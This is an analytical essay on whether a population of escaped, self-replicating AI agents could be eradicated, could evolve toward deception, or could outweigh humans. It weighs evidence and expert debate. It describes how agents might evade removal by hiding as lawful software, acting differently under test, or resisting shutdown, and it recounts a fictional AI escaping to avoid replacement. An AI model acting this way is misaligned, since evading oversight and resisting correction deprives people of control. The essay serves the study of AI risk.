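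People have eradicated some things that copy themselves. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, three years after the last natural infection and 13 years after it intensified its campaign. It helped that the virus infected only humans, that it caused a rash anyone could recognise, and that vaccination gave lasting protection. According to *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020), people have also eradicated rinderpest, a virus that devastated cattle and related animals, worldwide.

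Smallpox also survived in laboratory stocks, which caused one more death in 1978, when a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught the disease from virus kept in her building. Governments then gathered the known stocks into two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. This was possible because few institutions held the virus and growing it takes skill. A popular open-weight model would have thousands of holders to find, and each could make another copy in minutes.

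Pest eradication has its longest history on islands. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* reports at least 1,300 attempts to remove vertebrates from islands worldwide, starting with the removal of goats from Norfolk Island in 1857, which was apparently the first success. Bomford and O'Brien knew of no well-established introduced pest that anyone had eradicated from a continent, despite many attempts. People have since attempted eradications on larger islands and on continents.

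Even on an island, removing the last few animals can take much of the work. The campaign against goats on Raoul Island, which covers less than 30 square kilometres, took 12 years. The survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and their birth rate doubled because each had more food. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and removing the last five cost $10,000 each. Bomford and O'Brien quote a New Zealand colleague's warning that killing 99% of a population is a failure if the aim is eradication.

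### Bomford and O'Brien's conditions

Bomford and O'Brien give six conditions for eradicating a pest. The first three in the table below are essential, and the other three determine whether eradication is better than continued control. The goat column gives their verdicts, and the last column applies the conditions to AI.

| Condition | Feral goats in mainland Australia | An uncontrolled AI population |
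|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces growth at every population density | Probably not met | Possible on machines that get updates, doubtful elsewhere |
| There is no immigration | Not met | Not met while people can launch open-weight models |
| Every animal that can breed is at risk | Probably met | Not met for copies that defenders can't reach |
| People can detect animals at low density | Probably not met | Probably not met |
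| Eradication is worth more than continuing control | Probably not met | Depends on the damage |
| Society and politics allow it | Unclear | Unclear |

Software is in one respect easier to remove than goats. A hunter has to find each goat, but an automatic update that removes malware costs about as much for a million machines as for a hundred. The expense comes from machines that get no updates, and a growing share of the agent's remaining copies would be on these as defenders cleared the others. The surviving copies would also have less competition for vulnerable machines, much as Raoul Island's surviving goats had more to eat.

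An eradication attempt fails if even one essential condition is unmet, and the condition most clearly unmet is that no new individuals join the population. Recreational hunters in Australia are thought to have released goats to hunt, and Bomford and O'Brien also doubt that anyone could eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets. Companies and households will likewise keep running AI agents lawfully, and a few of those agents will escape.

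Not every copy would be at risk either. A defender may have no legal power over a server in another country and no way of knowing what is on a disconnected drive. In Britain, campaigns against muskrats and coypus succeeded while one against mink failed, even though mink breed more slowly, probably because mink travel much further. AI agents can travel to another continent in the time it takes to send a file, so the best time to eradicate an escaped agent is while it is still on a few known machines and before anyone has published its weights.

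Detection is difficult partly because there are many lawful agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, so finding an agent doesn't show whether a person is in charge of it. One member of a population can sometimes be used to find the others. Pest controllers sometimes put a radio collar on a goat and follow it to the remaining herd, and the Mozi researchers similarly asked infected machines for their lists of other infected machines. This method would not work on agents that keep no such lists, just as the collar doesn't work for less sociable animals like feral pigs.

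Whether eradication is worth the cost depends on how much people value the distant future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a benefit of $100 in 30 years is worth about $6 today, so paying a little every year for suppression looks better than paying a large sum now. This reasoning would be wrong if a suppressed population could later cause a permanent loss of control, but that can't be assumed here because the rest of the argument has to establish it.

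Public opinion can also stop a campaign that would otherwise work. When the US Navy tried to shoot the goats on San Clemente Island from helicopters, the group Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to switch to nonlethal methods, which didn't work. British muskrat trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat. A campaign against AI agents that shut down seven lawful accounts for every uncontrolled one would probably provoke opposition quickly.

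### What people could do at scale

Patching works like vaccination. If copies try machines at random and people patch a fraction v of the vulnerable ones, R falls to R(1 − v). Bringing R down to 1 would require patching only a sixth of those machines if R started at 1.2, but four-fifths if it started at 5. Patching also costs less than the other options. The main costs are testing updates and replacing devices whose makers no longer support them. The owner of an infected television box has little reason to pay for a new one, so governments might have to pay for replacements or make sellers support their devices for longer.

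Identity checks would make it harder for agents to rent computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal register in which each copy of an agent traces back to a responsible person or company. The register would restrict an unregistered copy only where banks, airlines and other businesses refused to deal with it. Those refusals would reduce the income of an agent that needs customers, but would not stop an agent running on a hijacked device. Identity checks would mostly burden honest customers, who would face delays, rejected applications and less privacy.

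Governments could also track data-centre chips and withhold new ones from buyers who can't say what they are for. This would limit how large and capable an AI population could become, but it would take years to have much effect, because chips already sold would keep working. It also wouldn't cover the graphics cards and household devices that people already own. Withholding chips from everyone would be far more expensive, since hospitals, banks and factories need them too.

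A global network shutdown would be far more disruptive than a local one. Cutting off one data centre stops the copies in it and interrupts service for the customers who share the building. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined global measures that the United States could take quickly and alone: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that hunt other AI. He found none of them reliable.

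A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong enough pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, especially in data centres. The pulses might damage the power grid more than the AI, and other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for an attack. It is hard to imagine an AI population harmful enough to justify this, and Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

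Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard. The network has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, along with private links and satellites. The United States could probably disrupt the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But software can bypass that system by using the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer expects any shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm, though he puts no dollar figure on it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise the removal of every copy without the internet.

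Vermeer thinks AI tools look more promising, though still speculative. Some would compete with the uncontrolled AI for computing power, while others would spread from machine to machine and delete it. Defenders could run these tools in whole data centres, while the uncontrolled AI would have to use whatever hardware it could find. But a tool independent enough to defeat that AI might also escape human control.

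Vermeer's paper is good evidence that no single country has an emergency switch, but it doesn't prove that people couldn't remove an AI population. Vermeer assumes an AI that threatens humanity as a whole and can function without human maintainers, which is much more than a self-sustaining population needs. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and says that these would probably be better where people can identify the targets. Suppression would more likely work through years of patching and account closures by many countries, which the paper barely covers.

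Coordination may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. RAND says they learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack, because the answer shaped how other countries would respond. At an R of 1.2, a week's delay would let the population grow by about 14% with a ten-day generation, or to three and a half times its size with a one-day generation.

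Even once officials know what they are dealing with, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across the open internet, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, points out. Each company can stop the agents it runs, and a software registry can withdraw a dangerous program. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but cloud companies, registries and identity providers have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have. A company that acted first would interrupt service to its own paying customers, perhaps to stop an agent that had already moved to a competitor's servers.

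## Whether selection would turn the population against human interests

Patching and account closures take years, and the agents could change in the meantime. The argument next claims that selection would move them away from human interests, even if the people who started the population meant well. An uncontrolled population is one that nobody has the power to direct, so something else has to determine how its members behave. That could be their original instructions, goals they retain, or natural selection.

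### What natural selection needs

Natural selection happens in any population whose members differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer successors because of them. AI agents could meet all three conditions. They would differ if further training had changed some agents' weights, or if they carried different notes, tools and instructions. A copy would inherit whichever of these files its parent gave it. An agent whose notes helped it find computing power that others missed would leave more copies with the same notes.

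Even a small advantage can spread. Suppose a population holds steady at 1,000 copies, and one of them has a change that makes its line reproduce 5% faster per generation than the rest. The variant starts at 0.1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 999, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.05. It reaches half of the population after n generations, where

1.05ⁿ = 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142.

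That is about five months if a generation lasts a day, and about twelve years if it lasts a month. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small replicators on household devices might take days to double in number, so a generation would be much closer to a day than to a month.

The variant would be hard to notice for most of that time, since it would still make up only about 12% of the population after 100 generations. Most such variants would never get that far. In the Poisson model from the previous section, a copy that leaves 1.05 successors on average has only about a 9% chance of founding a lasting line. Selection therefore needs a steady supply of useful variants, and it isn't obvious that software would provide one.

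### Exact copies and edited notes

Living things mutate because they can't copy their genes perfectly, but computers can copy files perfectly, or very nearly. A program can compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, and discard any copy that doesn't match the original. An escaped model's weights could stay identical for thousands of generations this way, and selection can't change a population of identical copies.

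This is a good reply for the weights, but agents also change parts of themselves on purpose. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list rewriting, further training, merging models and making new tools among the sources of variation. If an agent edits its notes and passes them on, a checksum confirms only that the edited version arrived intact.

Only some agents with a notes file would evolve. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes last beyond the current session, some signal of success guides them, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. Many agents in use today meet only some of these conditions.

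Exact copying also makes the population more vulnerable, because one patch could remove every identical copy, whereas a more varied population is more likely to include a survivor. If defenders got good at removing one kind of agent, they would give an advantage to agents that differed from it.

Copying errors can also return if a model does the copying itself. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, researchers trained small networks to classify images and to reproduce a string of 100 bits that encoded their own design. Networks that classified images more accurately had more offspring, and mistakes in reproducing the string became mutations. An AI agent that rewrote its instructions from memory might make similar mistakes, though it would have little reason to do that if it could copy the file.

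The best evidence on inherited notes comes from Anthropic's October 2026 study, in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes from earlier instances about setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Biologists call this kind of inheritance, in which offspring receive what their parents acquired during life, Lamarckian. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) applies the term to AI systems whose successors inherit learned improvements, and uses "Darwinian" only for selection among variants that already exist.

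The experiment demonstrates inheritance, and the instances improved strikingly fast. In five generations, natural selection would have raised a variant with a 5% advantage only from 0.1% of the population to 0.13%. But the reported result doesn't involve natural selection, because the instances weren't competing for computing power and those with better notes didn't leave more copies. They did better because they had their predecessors' notes, much as a new employee benefits from handover notes.

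Learning and selection can change a population in different directions. Learning makes an agent better at whatever it is trying to do, so an agent trying to serve customers will serve them better if it keeps better notes. Selection favours only traits that lead to more copies. If most of the change in a population came from learning, its behaviour would depend heavily on the agents' goals and much less on which traits help copies survive.

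### Why selection might favour deception

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of the evolutionary argument in 2023. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whatever the motive. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent models that turn out to be harder to understand. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume malice, but a trait can be selfish in this sense without being very dangerous.

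In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie and Gédéon apply the same reasoning to agents that have already escaped, and expect selection to push them "toward a full takeover eventually". Their example of playing dead comes from a simulation of evolution in which the experimenter deleted digital organisms that copied themselves too quickly during a test. The organisms that survived copied slowly only while being tested, without any awareness that they were deceiving anyone.

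The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose that in each generation, inspections remove 10% of the copies that behave openly but only 5% of those that look like ordinary lawful software. The concealed copies then survive at 0.95/0.90 times the rate of the open ones, an advantage of about 5.6%, slightly more than in the example above. Agents that comply with shutdown orders will also leave fewer copies than agents that don't. It seems very likely that selection would favour resistance to removal in any population that people were trying to remove, provided that some copies already resisted more than others.

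But resisting removal is different from harming people. Owners would probably throw away a television box that a copy had made unusable, while a copy that used a little spare computing power might run for years, as Conficker did once it was harmless. Agents that paid for their own servers would need to get money from customers or victims, and customers return to agents that do good work. Selection could therefore produce agents that are hard to get rid of but fairly mild, or agents that live by fraud, depending on which paid better.

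Selection alone is even less likely to produce a takeover. A copy that uses its computing power to weaken human institutions has less left for reproducing, while every other copy shares the benefit. Copies that left this work to others would therefore tend to displace it. By contrast, the cells of an animal's body cooperate closely because they are nearly identical genetically. Copies with the same weights and instructions might cooperate in the same way, so the takeover claim is more plausible for a population of near-clones. But such a population would also have the least variation for selection to act on.

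### Domesticated and feral machines

People control the reproduction of most AI systems today. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use this fact to answer Hendrycks, comparing AI development with domestication. Dog breeders chose which dogs had puppies and mostly selected against aggression. Companies likewise decide which models to copy, improve or retire, and their customers generally want models that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich accept that this is selection in the minimal sense, but they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more foresight guides it, and that even a fiercely competitive market might not favour selfish machines.

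The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. In April 2026 they published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, the paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from the open environment.

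Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of very complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Even a long run of successful tests leaves room for such failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, and a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, so a breeder who wants a more useful system may have to accept a less controllable one.

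The two sides disagree mainly about AI that companies build and sell. They largely agree about an uncontrolled population, which is an ecosystem scenario by definition. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. He finds it strange that people worried about AI pay more attention to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system would seek power, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions. He also warns, in an article for Human Progress, against creating AI systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. His disagreement with Müller and colleagues' paper is about how close the danger is.

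Domestication is a reason to think that such a population may not arise from ordinary products, but it is much less reassuring once one exists. An agent that escaped from a company would still begin with the habits its training gave it, including any reluctance to deceive people. Selection could remove those habits only if variants without them appeared and did better, which might take a long time if the weights did not change. But an agent that somebody had deliberately trained to ignore shutdown requests would do so from the start, without any selection.

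In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues also suggest that AI becoming complex enough to evolve further complexity may be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability across the board. If they are right, a population of fairly simple agents could become dangerous over many generations. This would require useful variants to keep appearing, which nobody has shown for agents of this kind.

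### Goals that agents might protect

Agents that can plan might interfere with their own evolution. An agent with a goal has a reason to ensure that its successors share that goal, because a successor with other goals would use its computing power for something else. An AI agent could test a copy before deploying it, whereas animals can't inspect their offspring's instincts before birth. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that evolution among AI systems that design their successors will differ radically from biological evolution.

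Even without selection, goals can change as errors and edits accumulate, which is called goal drift. If each act of copying has a 1% chance of altering the goal, 24% of lineages will still have the original goal after 142 generations. If checking reduces that chance to 0.1%, 87% will. When altered copies reproduce faster, selection also gives these changes a direction.

Checking for drift is harder than checking for copying errors. Copies with identical weights and instructions should behave much the same in the same situation, but an agent that never changed either would adapt poorly. An agent that retrained its successor would need to tell from the new model's weights what it will aim at in unfamiliar circumstances, which human researchers have not yet learned to do. Checks also take time and computing power. A line of agents that reproduced 5% faster by skipping them could grow from 0.1%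 to half of the population in the same 142 generations.

The possibility that an AI population could protect its goals is a strong objection to the claim that selection must overwrite whatever its founders wanted. But preserving those goals helps people only if they were good to begin with, and a population launched to commit fraud would preserve that goal too.

### Tying machine reproduction to human welfare

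Selection needn't work against humans if AI can multiply only when humans do well. When separate living things become parts of one, they share a reproductive fate, according to *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) by Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. The institute's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares a possible union of humans and AI to the ancient fusion of two microbes that led to complex cells, and calls the idea speculative.

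One of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy and can't live outside it. A mitochondrion that kills its cell usually destroys itself too. If AI systems depended on particular people in the same way, selection would tend to remove variants that harmed those people.

Uncontrolled agents have no such tie. They would spread between strangers' machines, and an agent that ruined one machine's owner could already have copied itself to another machine. Human reproduction is also far too slow to keep them in check. At one generation a month, agents would go through 300 generations in 25 years, about one human generation. That is more than twice as many as the 5% variant needs to make up half of the population. Letting an AI copy itself only with its users' approval would create a faster tie, but that is domestication again, and it fails for the agents that escape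 it.

Even if a human and an AI formed a successful union, selection would favour whatever helped the pair reproduce, which can differ from what people want. For example, many people choose to have few children or none, and selection would work against an AI that helped them do so.

### What people have observed, and what would be evidence

Researchers have watched programs evolve since the early 1990s, when the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray made the copying imperfect so that the programs would mutate. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs, which copied themselves faster, spread first. Then came parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, followed by programs that were immune to the parasites and others that exploited the parasites.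 Cooperation also appeared, and Ray had designed none of these behaviors.

More recent simulations have more elaborate agents. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes one in which agents that were better at gathering resources reproduced more, so their traits spread. The researchers varied the quality of the agents' senses and the size of their world to see how these affected behaviour.

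These simulations are good evidence that selection works on software and can produce exploitation nobody intended. But the researchers built in reproduction, inheritance and a source of variation from the start, so the simulations are only weak evidence about how quickly selection would work on AI agents outside a laboratory.

No published evidence shows natural selection in escaped AI agents. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and that others made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. But their source for the unauthorised copies is Palisade's experiment, in which the researchers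 had told the agents to do this. Müller and colleagues also write that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Rana and Singh propose checking deployed systems for five properties: the ability to create new instances, changes that persist and get passed on, ways of producing variation, pressures that favour some variants over others, and access to an outside environment such as a browser or a cloud account. They want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of instructions, memories, tools and merged models, so that investigators could trace which version came from which. These records would help with agents that a company runs. Uncontrolled agents would leave no such records, so investigators would have to reconstruct the lineage from captured copies, much as virologists do with virus samples.

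A system could have all five properties without having evolved. Convincing evidence of evolution would have to link an inherited trait to leaving more copies, without a person choosing which systems get copied. For example, investigators might find that captured copies with a certain change in their instructions had more descendants than close relatives without it, in several separate lineages. They would also have to rule out a person releasing improved versions, as malware makers do, and agents learning from one another's notes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared thousands of messages, so a useful trick can spread through a group without any agent reproducing.

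Timing would make selection difficult to detect. A trait with a 5% advantage takes about 17 generations to go from 10% to 20% of a population, which is under three weeks if generations are daily and almost a year and a half if they are monthly. To detect that change reliably, investigators would need roughly 200 captured copies from the start of the period and another 200 from the end. The captured copies would also have to be representative, and a trait that helped copies avoid capture would be rarer in the sample than in the population.

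## Whether a population that cannot be removed would come to outweigh humans

People have never managed to eradicate rats, influenza or organised crime, yet none of these controls humanity's long-run future. The same could be true of an uncontrolled AI population. Even if people could never eradicate it, and selection made its members dishonest and hard to catch, it might remain an expensive nuisance. To conclude that humans would lose control, we also need a reason to expect the population to grow until its behaviour, rather than human choice, determined the long-run future. In this section, control means steering that future.

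Rats stop multiplying when they run out of food, and they have never learned to produce more. Criminals can learn, save and invest, but they live off a much larger economy, which also pays for the police. Gangs do govern some towns and neighbourhoods, mostly where the state is weak. To outweigh humans, an AI population would have to keep growing after it ran out of easy victims and customers, and grow faster than everything else, including the AI that companies and governments run. It would also have to turn its resources into influence over what societies do, which wealth alone doesn't guarantee.

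### The arithmetic of shares

Computing power is probably the best single measure of an AI population's weight, because it limits both how many agents can run and how capable they can be. Let r be the population's computing power divided by everyone else's. If the population's computing power grows by a fraction g each year and everyone else's by h, then after t years

r(t) = r(0) × ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ.

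Suppose the AI population starts with 0.1% of the world's computing power, a ratio of 1 to 999 with the rest. If its computing power doubles every year while the rest grows by 50%, the ratio rises by a third each year. The two are equal when (4/3)ᵗ = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln(4/3) ≈ 24 years.

If the population grows by 40% a year instead, it never catches up. Its share falls to about 0.02% after 24 years, even though its computing power grows more than 3,000-fold. Someone who counted only agents would see alarming growth while the population's share was shrinking.

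| Population's growth per year | Everyone else's growth per year | Result, starting from a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 200% | 50% | Parity after about 10 years |
| 100% | 50% | Parity after about 24 years |
| 60% | 50% | Parity after about 107 years |
| 50% | 50% | Share stays at 0.1% |
| 40% | 50% | Share halves about every 10 years |
| 40% | 0% | Parity after about 21 years |

The starting share matters less than the growth rates. If the AI population doubles every year while the rest grows by 50%, starting ten times smaller delays it by only eight years. But the advantage has to last for decades. If the population doubled every year for five years and then slowed to 40% annual growth, its share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%, then fall back to 0.1% about 21 years later.

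Even 0.1% of the world's AI compute would be a lot for an AI population to hold. If all the world's AI chips together equalled ten million H100s (an illustrative round number), 0.1% would be 10,000 H100s. That is 250 times the compute of the Kimwolf botnet, whose two million devices equal about 40 H100s at most. If a population started with Kimwolf's compute and doubled it every year while human-controlled compute grew 50% a year, it would take about 43 years to reach parity.

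Parity in computing power is only a rough marker of when the agents would outweigh people. Small groups have ruled large countries by controlling their armies, and agents with half of the world's chips could still lose the use of them if people controlled the power stations. Past parity, though, people could no longer rely on having more computing power.

### What sets the growth rates

An uncontrolled population might grow very fast at first. Zhou and Freeman estimated a doubling time of days for small replicators on household devices. Growth could continue at that rate only until the agents had taken most of the machines they could reach. After that, the population could grow only as fast as the supply of machines within its reach, so its share of the world's computing power would rise or fall depending on whether that supply grew faster or slower than the world's total.

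Theft and fraud could pay for the early growth, but the amount available to steal is limited, and victims improve their defences. Hijacking also yields many machines but relatively little computing power. One commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's post suggested that agents skilled at hacking might take over more than 90% of the internet, and so have more computing power than the AI companies. But a billion television boxes would equal only about 20,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the ten million in the example. Gaming computers and badly secured data centres would each provide much more computing power, but their owners are more likely to notice.

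Legal income looks more promising for the agents, but competition would limit the growth it could fund. In Segerie and Gédéon's example, a chip costs $1 an hour to rent, and an agent that can always earn at least that much can start something like an exponential process. If agents earned $1.20 for every dollar of rent and spent it all on renting chips, their number would double in under four hours. Even with a 1% profit, it would double in about three days. But any company could do the same with lawful agents, so the price of the work would fall, or the rent would rise, until the profit was nearly gone.

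Another commenter made this argument in 2024, predicting that agents run by companies would use up the opportunities that uncontrolled agents need. Uncontrolled agents could save money by ignoring taxes and regulations, but they would have to pay to stay hidden, and many customers prefer a supplier they can sue.

Better models would let the population do more with each chip. It could adopt any stronger open-weight model that a company published, but so could everyone else, and companies often keep their best models to themselves. To gain on the leading companies, the population would have to do its own research with far fewer chips.

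Chip supply may matter most over the long run, because only a few companies make advanced chips and they could be made to check their buyers. In 2024 the checks on renting chips were loose. Someone in the same discussion reported renting 24 H100s the week before without proving their identity. If checks stayed loose, a population with money could keep buying chips along with everyone else, but if sellers and cloud companies became stricter, it would increasingly depend on old hardware while others moved to better chips.

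Defenders could use their own AI to slow the population's growth by finding agents and closing security holes before the agents exploit them. But defenders have to protect many machines, and an agent needs only one poorly protected machine, so some agents might keep running even if defenders had far more computing power.

### The exchange under Segerie and Gédéon's post

In the comments on the 2024 post, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called autonomous replication "just not a very compelling threat model". He argued that agents at the fringes of society would have to evade constant attempts to detect them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would somehow have to fool the police.

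Ngo accepted that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could do all of this, and that its escape would be terrible. For models at around human level, he worried more about the millions of AI systems that people would deploy on purpose, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research. He compared fear of escaped agents to fear of North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to invent something far worse than nuclear weapons. In his analogy, North Korea, the smaller danger, would fall further behind, and a world with the will to stop the race could deal with North Korea too.

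Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Ngo was probably right, at maybe 60%, but didn't find that reassuring enough. He mainly worried about what would happen if governments and companies slowed AI development because it had become dangerous. Uncontrolled agents would not slow down, and they might overtake the companies that did. They would also be harder to find and stop than an AI project run by humans, which needs employees. Greenblatt guessed that powerful AIs outside human control might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

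He also stressed that such agents would have vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, more than any human organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He also thought it would be relatively easy to stop agents paying for computing power, even if their crimes were hard to stop.

The table above gives Greenblatt's worry some support. A population that grows by 40% a year falls behind a world growing by 50%, but reaches parity in about 21 years if the rest of the world stops growing. But the agents probably couldn't keep up that growth if the slowdown also limited the supply of chips. Ngo similarly said that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle escaped agents. Greenblatt answered that fully cutting them off might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down. Even if he is right, throttling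 them would be enough to keep their share small.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, made the most careful case that the agents would persist. Many powerful chips are already in private hands around the world, and nobody tracks them. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, removing them might be as hard as eliminating an insurgency or a hacker network. He didn't think the agents would need superhuman ability for this, and he thought removing them might be this hard even if the world made a concerted effort.

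Wijk made clear that he was not claiming that uncontrolled agents could get 5% of the world's graphics chips, or that the ability to survive would be enough for a takeover. He expected that the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as people handled new chips with increasing care. This is the case in the 40% row of the table, where the population lasts and may even grow but matters less each year.

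Wijk and Greenblatt also estimated what it would take to run a very large model on scattered machines. Wijk assumed a model of about ten terabytes, split across 160 H100s in 20 machines joined by an ordinary data-centre connection. He concluded that this was borderline but would probably work, at about 15,000 tokens per second. That would be enough for 300 agents if each used 50 tokens per second, or about two agents per chip.

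On those assumptions, a million agents would need about 530,000 H100s. That is 5.3% of the ten million in the earlier example, which is more than Wijk was willing to predict. Agents built on small models would need far fewer chips but would be less skilled. The vast skilled workforce Greenblatt described would therefore need a vast number of chips, which strengthens Ngo's point about detection.

Segerie conceded that some of the post's language was "a bit too much". He also agreed with Ngo that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, and said the agents would improve mainly because open-source developers would make models smaller, cheaper and easier to run across several machines. He still defended the phrase "point of no return", because such agents might be very hard to stop. That is a reason to expect the agents to persist, but his critics mostly doubted that their persistence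 would lead to anything worse.

Ngo, Greenblatt and Wijk all expected human-level agents to have trouble competing with leading companies unless something held the companies back. They also agreed that an AI might do serious harm from inside a company. Greenblatt pointed out that a model too weak to survive on its own could still misuse the access its developer gave it. Wijk accepted the correction and narrowed his claim to agents operating independently.

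### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Alvin Ånestrand, 2025) describes in detail how a large population of uncontrolled agents might develop. It follows *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI agents, but changes the story from mid-2026 onwards.

In Ånestrand's scenario, a developer creates the first AI able to replicate over the cloud in early 2026, and a sufficiently capable open-weight model follows about six months later. Some people launch agents carelessly, and others give them money and tell them to multiply. By November 2026, about 100,000 agents are running. Ånestrand assumes that 70% of them exist to earn money, 20% engage in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals such as helping as many people as possible, and 3% are destructive. Most of the earners send part of their income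 to whoever launched them, but he counts them as rogue because nobody can control them any more.

In early 2027 OpenBrain's much stronger model, Agent-2, leaks and replaces most of the existing agents. The population grows tenfold in about five months, to about one million by roughly April, and then by only 70%, to 1.7 million by the middle of the year. Its big jump in ability comes from the leak. The agents' own attempts at improvement are limited to further training and better software around the model, because they lack the computing power for anything more ambitious.

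These agents do a lot of damage but don't run the world. They commit fraud and attack power grids and water plants, though most of the attacks fail. A terrorist group uses a small cluster of Agent-2 copies to develop a biological weapon that may be the source of a pandemic that August. Governments suppress the most harmful agents first, but can't remove every agent without shutting down most data centres. Hundreds of thousands of agents and a few million people also support a movement for AI rights.

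The ending depends mostly on the assumption that Agent-4, a far more capable AI, escapes from OpenBrain in October 2027 after discovering that the company intends to replace it with a safer system. Once free, it copies itself widely and develops a still more capable successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly building a superintelligence with goals that suit people, along with secure new hardware that uncontrolled AI can't use. Agent-5 then accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

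Without Agent-4, the scenario would contain a persistent population of weaker agents, and governments would be learning to restrict the agents' computing power. The constant crises these agents cause even help keep the two countries willing to work together. In a reply below the LessWrong copy of the scenario, someone who appears to be Ånestrand says he first expected larger effects, but concluded that Agent-2 was too large a model for the population to exceed a few million.

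Ånestrand also compared four other fictional scenarios while planning his own. In the two where an escaped AI overcomes humanity within months, the AI is extremely capable and has enormous computing power, either at its developer or on hijacked devices. Another scenario begins with several weak agents leaking onto the internet, and they are only one of many things changing society. These stories aren't evidence about what will happen, but they indicate that their writers thought an escaped AI would need more than persistence to win.

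Events in 2026 have matched parts of Ånestrand's timeline. Palisade published its replication experiment in May, around when he expected a capable open-weight model. In a March commentary for Fortune (2026), Krueger listed three incidents from a three-week period. One involved the agent that deleted Yue's emails. In the others, an agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, and a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The mining agent is closest to Ånestrand's money-earning agents, but it had not set up a growing population.

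His AI-only online communities also have a real counterpart, Moltbook. It attracted 2.6 million registered agents, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents behave in realistic settings. That is more than Ånestrand's entire population in mid-2027, but a registered agent isn't necessarily outside human control. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September, volunteers were finding more sites where rogue agents had gathered, besides the German wiki that thousands of them had used.

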